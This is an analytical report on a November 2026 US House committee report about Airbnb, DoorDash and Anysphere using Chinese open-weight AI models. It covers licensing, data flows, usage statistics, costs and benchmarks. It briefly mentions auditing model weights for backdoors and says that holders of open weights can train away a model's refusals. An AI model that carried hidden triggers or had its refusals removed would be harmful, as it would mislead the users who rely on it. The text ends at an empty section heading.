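# The November 2026 House report on US companies' use of Chinese AI models

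## The report, its authors and the meaning of "open-weight"

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives released a 50-page report on American companies' use of artificial intelligence models developed in China. The chairmen are John Moolenaar of Michigan, who leads the Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York, who leads the Homeland Security Committee. They allege that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese models that anyone can download, that Chinese developers gained much of those models' ability by copying American systems, and that the Chinese government promotes the models abroad to create dependence. Their case studies are the short-term rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery platform DoorDash, and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool.

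Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". The two committees behind the report headlined their press releases differently. In the headline of its release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China claimed that China is trying to get US companies "addicted" to Chinese models. Garbarino's committee made a narrower demand in the headline of its own release, carried by Targeted News Service, calling for the removal of Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. One could accept that demand and still doubt the claim about Beijing's motives.

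### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. A developer produces them by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and sells access to it. Customers send questions over the internet to computers run by the developer or an authorised host, and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that people can then run the model on their own computers, study it and modify it.

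Suppose a furniture retailer wants software to answer customers' emails about late deliveries. If it chooses a closed model, it sends every email to an outside host and pays for each use. If it chooses an open-weight model, it downloads the file once, loads it onto servers it owns or rents in Ohio, and processes the emails there. The developer sees none of the emails, doesn't have to be paid, and may never learn that the retailer exists. If the answers are too stiff, the retailer can train the model further on a few thousand of its own past replies. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes some of the numbers in the file. The original model is called the base model. The retailer can rename its own fine-tuned version and build it into a product.

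Payments to Chinese developers are therefore a poor measure of how widely their models have spread. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency account of the report. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

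The Commission calls a model "fully open-source" only if its developer releases the code and training data as well as the weights. A company that has only the weights can test how the model behaves, but it cannot look up what the developer trained it on.

A company can use a Chinese model without downloading it. It can send text to the Chinese developer's own service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, or it can pay an American hosting firm to run the model. Where the data goes depends more on that choice than on where the developer is based. This weakens an early concern of the chairmen, who warned Airbnb in April that data sent to a remote service might fall within reach of Chinese law. By November, IANS reports, they accepted that a company that hosts the models in the United States is far less likely to send its users' data to China.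 Airbnb runs its versions on US-based servers.

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, just as they can a closed one, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. In defining open-weight models, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) misleadingly states that they "lack guardrails" against misuse. The chairmen themselves described a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests until someone altered it, according to Bot Mutiny.

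### How the inquiry ran

Moolenaar and Garbarino opened the inquiry on 29 April 2026 with letters to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere. Brian Chesky of Airbnb had said in October 2025 that his company relied on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was "fast and cheap". In March 2026 an independent developer had discovered that Anysphere's Composer 2 was built on a base model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Six days before the letters went out, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Garbarino's staff acknowledged in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) that distillation can be legitimate. The accusation concerned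 fraudulent accounts and breaches of American companies' terms of service.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made eight requests of Airbnb, with answers due by 13 May. They wanted to know:

- which Chinese models the company was using, testing or considering, for what purpose, and whether it ran them itself or through someone else;
- whether it had checked the weights before deployment, and whether anyone had audited them for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present;
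- how it had compared Chinese models with others on cost, performance, security and legal risk;
- what it knew about the origin of the training data, including any sign of distillation from American models;
- what it had discussed with Chinese developers, where data went when it used their services, and how much customer data Chinese models had processed, month by month.

The letter to Anysphere contained six requests, several of them more pointed than those in the other letter. The chairmen asked for every document about Anysphere's choice of Moonshot's model as the base for Composer 2, including the alternatives it had considered and its internal discussions of whether and when to tell customers where the model came from. They also asked for its contracts with hosting firms and a full account of what happens to the code that customers type into Cursor. If Anysphere had never tested a Chinese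 model for security, they asked it to explain why. The chairmen told both companies to preserve their records and asked each to send staff to an in-person briefing by 20 May. Neither letter includes a subpoena.

In April, the chairmen told Chesky that firms adopting Chinese models were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". That month, a statement in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) described the two companies' decisions as a threat to critical infrastructure.

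The chairmen next wrote to DoorDash, on 31 July. Its co-founder Andy Fang had written publicly on 6 July that the company's internal code-review system sent harder tasks to an American model and lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The chairmen made seven requests, due on 14 August, and asked for a briefing by 21 August. They wanted an inventory of every Chinese model the company had evaluated or used since January 2025, its test results and risk assessments, monthly figures for use and cost, and any plan for replacing a model if access became restricted. They also asked when DoorDash had first heard the allegations against Moonshot and what it had done about them.

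This letter is much more careful than the April ones. The chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models may offer competitive performance at lower cost, and that running them on servers the user chooses may reduce some risks to data. They added that improper distillation by a developer would not, by itself, establish that its model contained malicious code. The committees had already held talks with Airbnb and Anysphere, which Garbarino's staff called "productive discussions" in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

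The two committees quoted the DoorDash letter differently. The letter calls for federal policy to "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models while strengthening American alternatives, and the Homeland Security Committee reproduced that wording. The House Select Committee on China's announcement quotes the letter as calling for policy to "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives. A company could satisfy the first wording by testing its Chinese models well and continuing to use them.

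ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* reported that, as of 17 August, neither side had said publicly whether DoorDash had handed anything over. By November, all three companies had supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS. In the foreword to the report, published on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the chairmen say they also received classified briefings, consulted cybersecurity executives and leading AI developers, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry representatives and academic researchers. They drew on published research and a joint September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

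This method has two limitations. The chairmen picked companies whose use of Chinese models was already public, so the cases can show how such use works but not how common it is. Bot Mutiny quotes the chairmen's description of the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The leading American AI developers also have a stake in the matter as witnesses, because they sell models that compete with the Chinese ones. The Anysphere letter cites complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic that Chinese companies had copied their models.

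### What the report contains

The chairmen organise the report around five findings, which come down to the following claims:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt the models for their cost, adaptability and near-leading performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches what the market wants.
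3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply their training data.
4. China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence, with state policy and capital behind it, and has begun to turn that position into revenue.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

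The report devotes about seven pages to Beijing's strategy and little more than one to how widely American companies use the models, according to its table of contents.

The report also uses different kinds of evidence for different claims. The companies' answers mostly concern how firms use Chinese models and why they choose them. The chairmen cite the September advisory to support the charge of copying. In the foreword, they point to a directive from China's State Council and writing by researchers at a Chinese state academy as evidence of Beijing's intentions. Their security case relies on testing by outside researchers, an American AI developer and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The seven months of work with Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash produced new facts about American business practice, but company records probably can't establish what the Chinese government wants.

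The report then makes twelve recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. Two short annexes cover Zhipu's connection with the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and state support for Chinese AI developers. A separate annex is classified.

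### Its standing, and the replies to it

The report is not law, so Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash came under no new legal duty on 20 November. In their letters, the chairmen base the inquiry on House rules and a House resolution that give their committees oversight of homeland security and of threats from the Chinese Communist Party. That authority lets the committees investigate and make recommendations. The recommendations would bind someone only if Congress passed a law or a federal agency acted under its existing powers.

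The chairmen also do not seem to accuse the companies of breaking existing law. Bot Mutiny found no such allegation, though its writer had read only about the first 20 pages, and IANS mentions none. The Department of War had listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company, but the chairmen acknowledged to DoorDash in July that this listing did not prohibit private companies from using Moonshot's models.

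Only Moolenaar and Garbarino signed the letters. They sent copies to Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrats on the two committees, but the November release carries only Republican names. The *Washington Examiner*'s *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) treated the inquiry as a Republican one from the start. The accounts of the report by IANS, Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quote no Democrats, which does not show whether Democrats agreed with the findings. Concern about Chinese AI has had support in both parties. In April 2025, by contrast with the November release, Moolenaar released a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek jointly with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the Select Committee's ranking Democrat (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil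 Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2026).

The companies have said little in public. Airbnb and Anysphere did not immediately respond to Jones (2026), whose Semafor report, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, broke the news of the April letters. None of the three immediately responded to Smalley in November. DoorDash did answer the July letter, in a statement that appears in Chinese in 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company supports American leadership in AI and wants the technology to benefit the real economy rather than only the largest companies. The statement as quoted does not address Kimi or security testing.

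As a result, most of what the public knows of the companies' side comes from the chairmen's summary. Readers can check the letters and much of the published research, but not the written answers, internal evaluations and briefing notes behind figures such as Airbnb's 80,000 AI-assisted exchanges a day, because the chairmen have not published those records. The annex is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it holds stronger proof of Beijing's intentions or only more detail on matters already public.

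## How Chinese models get into American products

In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. That is technically accurate. At each step, fewer people know where the model came from, and the Chinese developer may have no involvement after the download.

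### From release to product

The developer first uploads the weights to a public repository under its own name, with a licence. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the leading repository, counted more than two million public models there in 2025. At this point anyone can see that Alibaba made Qwen or that Moonshot made Kimi. Nobody has yet paid anything or transferred any customer data.

An engineer at an American company then downloads the files. The repository adds one to the model's download count, which may be the only record outside the company. The engineer knows which model it is, but the company's lawyers and security staff may not, because a free download produces no invoice or contract for them to review.

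The furniture retailer from the previous section would now fine-tune the model on its past replies. It pays whoever supplies the computers, and its customers' old emails go to those computers. Fine-tuning produces a new file, which the retailer can name as it likes. The retailer could also save work by starting from a version that a stranger has already adapted. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 such derivatives in the Qwen family, and over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen. A retailer that picks one of these has to trust that the stranger honestly recorded which model it came from.

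Next, the retailer needs somewhere to run its model. It can use its own machines, rent ordinary cloud servers and load the model itself, or use a specialist host that already runs popular open models and charges by use. A specialist host knows which model it is serving, whereas a cloud company may see only that a customer is using a lot of processing power. If the retailer rents, the owner of the computers receives the retailer's payment and the users' text.

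Finally, the retailer puts the model into a chatbot, which it may sell to other shops under a brand name. Messages from those shops' customers go through the retailer's system to the host. The shops learn that the base model is Chinese only if the retailer tells them or someone works it out from technical clues.

### Where the data goes

The weights are only a file and cannot send anything to China by themselves. A separate program loads them, feeds in the user's text and returns the answer. The company or its host controls that program, which needs no connection to the developer. In their research into Chinese military procurement, for example, the chairmen found a project that called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no link to the internet, according to IANS.

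A company that calls the Chinese developer's own API sends every request to the developer's servers. In their letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China argued that one prompt may reveal little, but many requests together expose business secrets, security designs and user data. They cited China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to support state intelligence work. This is a strong argument against sending customers' messages to Alibaba, but it has little bearing on a company that runs Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States.

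A Chinese-owned cloud company could operate a data centre in Virginia. That is presumably why the chairmen asked Anysphere who owns each firm that handles its users' data and where the firm is incorporated, as well as where the servers are. They also asked which contract terms let a host log customers' code, keep it or train on it, which customers would also want to know about an American model.

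### Airbnb

The Washington Examiner quoted Airbnb's Brian Chesky as saying the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny. The inquiry found that an AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

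Alibaba receives no payment for any of this. The service provider runs the computers that the messages pass through, so it presumably gets the fees. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny names the provider. Support messages on a rental platform can contain home addresses, door codes and payment disputes, so a guest worried about privacy has more reason to ask about the provider's contract than about where Alibaba is based.

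The figures show that Airbnb uses Qwen in daily operations, not just in a trial. Neither account gives Airbnb's total support traffic, so it is unclear how much of its customer service depends on Qwen.

### DoorDash

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried, or at least downloaded, models from six or more developers in China, according to Bot Mutiny. The company had also authorised 25 Chinese model families and deployed them in what it called a "non-trivial" way. That sounds like a large commitment, but DoorDash set the bar for "non-trivial" at $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family:

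25 families × $5,000 = $125,000

So DoorDash must have spent at least $125,000 on running all of them, roughly what an American company might pay one software engineer for a year. The true total could be far higher, since a single heavily used family might cost millions. The count is good evidence that DoorDash's engineers tried many Chinese models and that the company approved a lot of them for real work, but it is poor evidence of how much the company used them.

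The press accounts also don't define "family" or give the period over which the $5,000 had to build up. If the 25 families came from six developers, each had about four, so DoorDash was probably counting separate product lines or generations. The monthly figures that the chairmen requested in July would show the scale of use, but they have not been published.

Andy Fang had already described one use, code review. Smalley lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, and the inventory work is presumably DoorDash's. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, but one might take six months.

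Fang and Chesky had each disclosed their own company's use of Chinese models. In Anysphere's case, an outsider found the Chinese model first.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Anysphere released Composer 2 inside Cursor on 19 March 2026 and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to the chairmen's letter, the company said it had built the model by further training a base model and using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It did not identify the base model. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post by cozypet, the launch charts compared Composer 2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Anysphere's own earlier models, but left out Kimi K2.5.

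The next day, a developer who posts under the name Fynn was testing Cursor's API and got a response containing an internal model name that ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part is Kimi K2.5, with a "p" for the point, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. The "0317" looks like March 17, two days before the launch. Fynn posted the string, advising Cursor to "at least rename the model ID", and the post drew 444,000 views.

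Yulun Du, head of pretraining at Moonshot, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, and found it identical to Kimi's. He concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further fine-tuned version of Moonshot's model, and publicly asked Anysphere's chief executive, Michael Truell, why the company was not respecting the licence or paying fees. Two other Moonshot employees confirmed the connection in posts they later deleted.

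Anysphere acknowledged in stages that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a developer at the company, first wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model, and Anysphere's own training for the rest. He named Kimi K2.5 in a later post. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". If Robinson's estimate is right, Composer 2 may well behave quite differently from Kimi, but it would still have inherited anything Moonshot's training put into the weights that later training did not change.

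Moonshot's official account then responded very differently from Du. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks supplied the computers for the reinforcement learning and for running the finished model.

Anysphere needed such permission because of a clause in the licence. Kimi K2.5 is free to use, but a company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. cozypet puts Anysphere's revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the threshold. Cursor displayed only the name "Composer 2". Robinson responded that Anysphere complied through its terms with Fireworks. Whether an agreement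 with a host can replace a notice to users depends on a contract that the companies have not made public, but Cursor's customers would have been no better informed even if Moonshot had waived the notice.

The payments may also differ from those in the other two cases. IANS and Bot Mutiny both report that Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer, but neither says the same about Anysphere. Cursor's customers pay Anysphere, which uses Fireworks as its host. The term "commercial partnership" suggests that some money may reach Moonshot too, but Moonshot's post does not give an amount or make clear which companies signed the agreement.

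Customers' code goes to Cursor and, for Composer 2, on to Fireworks. Nothing in Moonshot's statement suggests that Moonshot receives the code. Still, the data is unusually sensitive. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China noted that a coding tool may take in project files, conversation history and indexed parts of a company's whole codebase, including login controls and cryptography. They said Cursor had over a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers. Composer 2 may have fewer, because Cursor also offers other models.

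cozypet argues that Anysphere's silence was normal for the industry. A company with a $29.3 billion valuation has reason to let investors think it built its own model, and few American companies want to advertise Chinese AI to corporate customers. These motives are plausible, but the evidence that many others are doing the same is mostly hearsay. A person quoted in The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) had "personally heard of" many prominent American start-ups beginning to train on Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80 percent of the open-source AI start-ups pitching to his firm build on Chinese models, according to APP's *China’s open-source AI models represent structural shifts to global AI economy*. His estimate covers only start-ups that have already chosen open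 models. It does not mean that 80 percent of all American AI start-ups use Chinese ones.

### Counting downloads

The chairmen cite a download figure to show that the three companies are part of a wider pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. Hugging Face published the same percentage in March 2026. *China is winning the open source AI race*, on daily.dev, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. If the chairmen used the Hugging Face figure, it covers a year that ended nine months before they published.

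The download count is also global, so a download by a student in Jakarta counts the same as one by a bank in Ohio. Automated systems that download a model again each time they test a piece of software add many more, and Hugging Face warns that this inflates the numbers for small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, a size that suits search, tagging and document processing. The count can also understate use, since Airbnb could in principle serve 80,000 exchanges a day from a single download.

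Analysts also get different shares from the same site's data. ARY News' *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals* reports a count of all downloads over a year, while The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a count limited to popular new models.

| Count | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads, MIT and Hugging Face study (ARY News) | 17.1% | 15.8% |
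| February 2025 to February 2026 (daily.dev) | 41% | 36.5% |
| Popular new models, 2025 (The Decoder) | 44.2% | 27.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from models with no clear nationality. Individuals and dispersed groups who adapt, compress and re-upload other people's models account for a large part of the site's traffic. An analyst has to decide whether to count an anonymous user's compressed copy of Qwen as Chinese, put it in a separate category, or exclude it.

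China leads in every row, and other work supports this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025. By March 2026 the gap exceeded 400 million downloads. The lead is well established among open models worldwide, but the count excludes businesses that pay for closed models.

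### The claim about 30 percent of workloads

In an April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen made the much bolder claim that Chinese models had reportedly risen from an estimated one percent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to an estimated 30 percent by the end of 2025. Their footnote cites a Medium blog post by Farhan Kabir. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had made the same claim in almost the same words four weeks earlier.

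The numbers very probably come from *State of AI* by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of different models. *State of AI* analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use. The weekly share of Chinese open models rose from as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent "in some weeks", and averaged about 13 percent over the year to November 2025.

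The 30 percent share was a peak in some weeks on one service, and is unlikely to have been the normal level even there. According to the same study, open models from all countries together made up about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, so a steady 30 percent for Chinese models would have left almost nothing for open models from other countries.

"Global AI workloads" also include far more than OpenRouter's traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues say that their data exclude enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. Questions typed into ChatGPT's own website do not pass through OpenRouter either. Some of the press left out these limits. ARY News, for example, used the headline *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, although the article does mention OpenRouter and the 13 percent average.

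The study is weak evidence about American businesses because more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, and more than half of the open-model use was roleplay and storytelling. Its data would also include almost none of Airbnb's use of Qwen models, assuming Airbnb reaches them directly through its service provider.

The chairmen's 30 percent figure has since become too low for OpenRouter. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from "a small fraction" of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. The March figure is doubtful, because cozypet reports that Chinese models were ahead of American ones on OpenRouter for two consecutive weeks early that month. The rise seems real, though, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) used OpenRouter's figures as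 evidence that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny mentions the 30 percent claim in its account of the November report, so the chairmen may have dropped it.

### Spending and website visits

A model's share of tokens can also rise much faster than its share of spending. If a company moves a task from a model that costs $10 per million tokens to one that costs $1, and then runs the task three times as often, its token use for that task triples while its bill for it falls by 70 percent. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's earnings per token fell by about 60 percent as the cheaper Chinese models spread.

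Spending data gives a more modest picture. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' payments, found that 6.1 percent of those buying AI paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). This measure has the advantage of covering businesses rather than hobbyists. But the platforms, which are the specialist hosts described earlier, also serve American open models, so some of the 6.1 percent may use no Chinese models. The figure also leaves out companies that load Qwen onto ordinary rented cloud servers themselves, however heavily they use it. Fortune adds that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate American businesses' AI purchases.

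In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked website visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services between April 2024 and May 2025. This method suits consumer chatbots. But it doesn't capture organisations that download an open model and run it privately, as Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out.

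Airbnb's assistant could therefore handle some 29 million exchanges a year and appear in these statistics as one download and an ordinary cloud bill. This supports the chairmen's claim that the use of Chinese models is hard to track. It also makes their claim of wide use across the American economy hard to check. A reliable figure would require asking a large sample of American companies which models they run, and the committees' case studies cover three companies.

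## Why companies choose Chinese models and what American ones offer

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash could all have used American models, and DoorDash uses both American and Chinese ones. In their second finding, the chairmen attribute the appeal of Chinese models to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best closed models. They add that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. The companies seem to have had good commercial reasons for their choices. The claim about American alternatives was weaker by 1 December, eleven days after the report came out, when Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo.

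### Cost

In June, *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models* (O'Claire, 2026) compared a price of $0.09 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with $5.00 for an Anthropic model, presumably per million tokens of text sent to the model. The American model cost more than 50 times as much, but a company would usually save less than that by switching to one of the best Chinese models.

Suppose a company has as much customer-service work as IANS reports for Airbnb, with 80,000 assistant exchanges and 250,000 case summaries a day. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

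- The model reads 2,000 tokens for each exchange and 3,000 for each summary, including its instructions.
- The company pays list prices all year. The estimate leaves out the text that the model writes, which would add to every bill.
- The closed model costs $5.00 per million tokens, as it did in June.
- A leading Chinese open-weight model costs 30 to 60 percent as much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives those two figures for open models against leading closed ones.
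- Ergo costs 10 percent less than the Chinese model. Amazon (2026) measured about that difference between Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tasks, and it may not hold for customer service.

The model would then read 910 million tokens a day:

80,000 × 2,000 + 250,000 × 3,000 = 910,000,000

| Hosted model | Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
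| Anthropic's closed model | $5.00 | $4,550 | $1.66 million |
| Leading Chinese open-weight model | $1.50 to $3.00 | $1,365 to $2,730 | $0.5 to $1.0 million |
| Ergo | $1.35 to $2.70 | $1,229 to $2,457 | $0.45 to $0.9 million |
| DeepSeek V4 at its June price | $0.09 | $82 | $30,000 |

The very low bill is for DeepSeek V4, while the models closest to the American leaders cut a company's bill by perhaps half. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. If input prices had also risen by a factor of 4.6, the last bill in the table would be about $138,000, still a twelfth of the closed model's.

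A saving of around $1 million a year is small for a company the size of Airbnb. Coding can cost far more, because models read and write a lot of text when they work on software. Amazon found that software tasks cost an average of $1.41 each with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If 1,000 engineers each gave a model ten tasks a day for 250 days, their company would pay about $3.5 million for Ergo, $4 million for Kimi and $35 million for Opus. Opus would complete more of the tasks, but with price differences this large, it makes sense for DoorDash to save its American model for the harder code reviews.

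These estimates assume that a specialist host runs the open models and keeps its machines busy with work from many customers. A company that buys its own servers also pays for them when they are idle. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo costs more when a company hosts it itself, and that some businesses pay more to keep their data in house.

Chinese state subsidies and copying from American models may have made the Chinese models cheaper to develop, but neither lowers the electricity bill of a company hosting them in Virginia. An American open-weight model of similar size and design should cost about as much to run there. To match Chinese prices, American developers mainly need to release good models of the right size.

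### What control of the weights allows

A customer of a closed service can write instructions for the model and give it documents to consult. Some developers of closed models also fine-tune models for customers, but they keep the resulting weights on computers they control. They can still raise the price, replace the model with a newer version or close the customer's account.

A company that holds the weights can do several things that its supplier would otherwise have to allow:

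- train the model as heavily as it likes, on data it never shows the developer;
- keep the same version for years, so that a tested product doesn't change unexpectedly;
- move to a cheaper host without changing models;
- compress the model to fit smaller machines, or run it with no internet connection;
- sell its own version, if the licence permits.

Anysphere needed this kind of control to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 through heavy training. It could not have trained a closed model this way without the developer's agreement.

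Microsoft (2026) made the same argument for businesses in general in an industry letter on open-weight models, arguing that customers want to avoid depending on a single provider and to keep the knowledge they build up over time. Mozilla gives two examples from outside the technology industry. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A company selling access to a closed model would have little reason to serve either group.

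The control that companies get from running open models also brings work. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27 percent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24 percent named maintenance, and only 17 percent said that the models were not good enough. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones, and half used both. Closed services usually come with security audits and privacy terms for sensitive data, which a company hosting its own model has to arrange itself.

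Companies want open-weight models because they can customise them, but an American open-weight model gives them the same control as a Chinese one. A company therefore has a reason to pick a Chinese model only if the Chinese ones are better, cheaper or available in more useful sizes.

### How close the performance is

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open-source software, found in September that open models had caught up in some kinds of work but not in others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. Kimi K3 also debuted in first place in a ranking based on developers' blind votes on website code.

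The gap was wider in professional work such as writing reports. Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on an Elo scale, the kind of rating that chess players have. By the standard formula, a 92-point lead means winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

The difference was even larger with very long documents. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Mozilla notes that the companies selling the models ran most of the tests it collected, so small differences mean little.

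Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time, using a progress index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that had scored at least as high and counted the days since that closed model's release. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

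A three-month lag behind the best models is long in AI research, but it makes little difference to a furniture retailer's customers. If last summer's best model could answer an email about a late sofa, an open model that matches it can do so now. A company that gives a model days of difficult software work has more reason to pay for the leading one. The chairmen's phrase "near-frontier performance" is therefore accurate for much of what businesses do, but it leaves out large gaps on the hardest tasks.

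### The claim that the best American model ranked tenth

The chairmen support their claim about weak American competition with the latest independent ranking they had looked at. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in that ranking, and six of the models ahead of it were Chinese.

Bot Mutiny does not give the ranking's name or date, both of which affect what tenth place means. Of the nine models ahead of the American one, three were not Chinese. Tenth place was respectable if those three were closed American models, since the list would then have covered both closed and open-weight models, but poor if the list covered only open-weight models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a plausible source, because analysts use it widely and it covers both kinds. Mozilla's copy of that index for 1 September had four closed models at the top, followed by four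 open ones.

Whichever ranking it was, it predates Ergo. Raschka gives Ergo 323 points, the highest score of any American open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before 3 December, so Ergo was about six months behind the closed models, while Kimi, the Chinese leader, was about three months behind. Raschka's comparison doesn't show how many other Chinese models fall between the two. By his measure, American open-weight models have lost ground since 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release.

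### Ergo and the other alternatives

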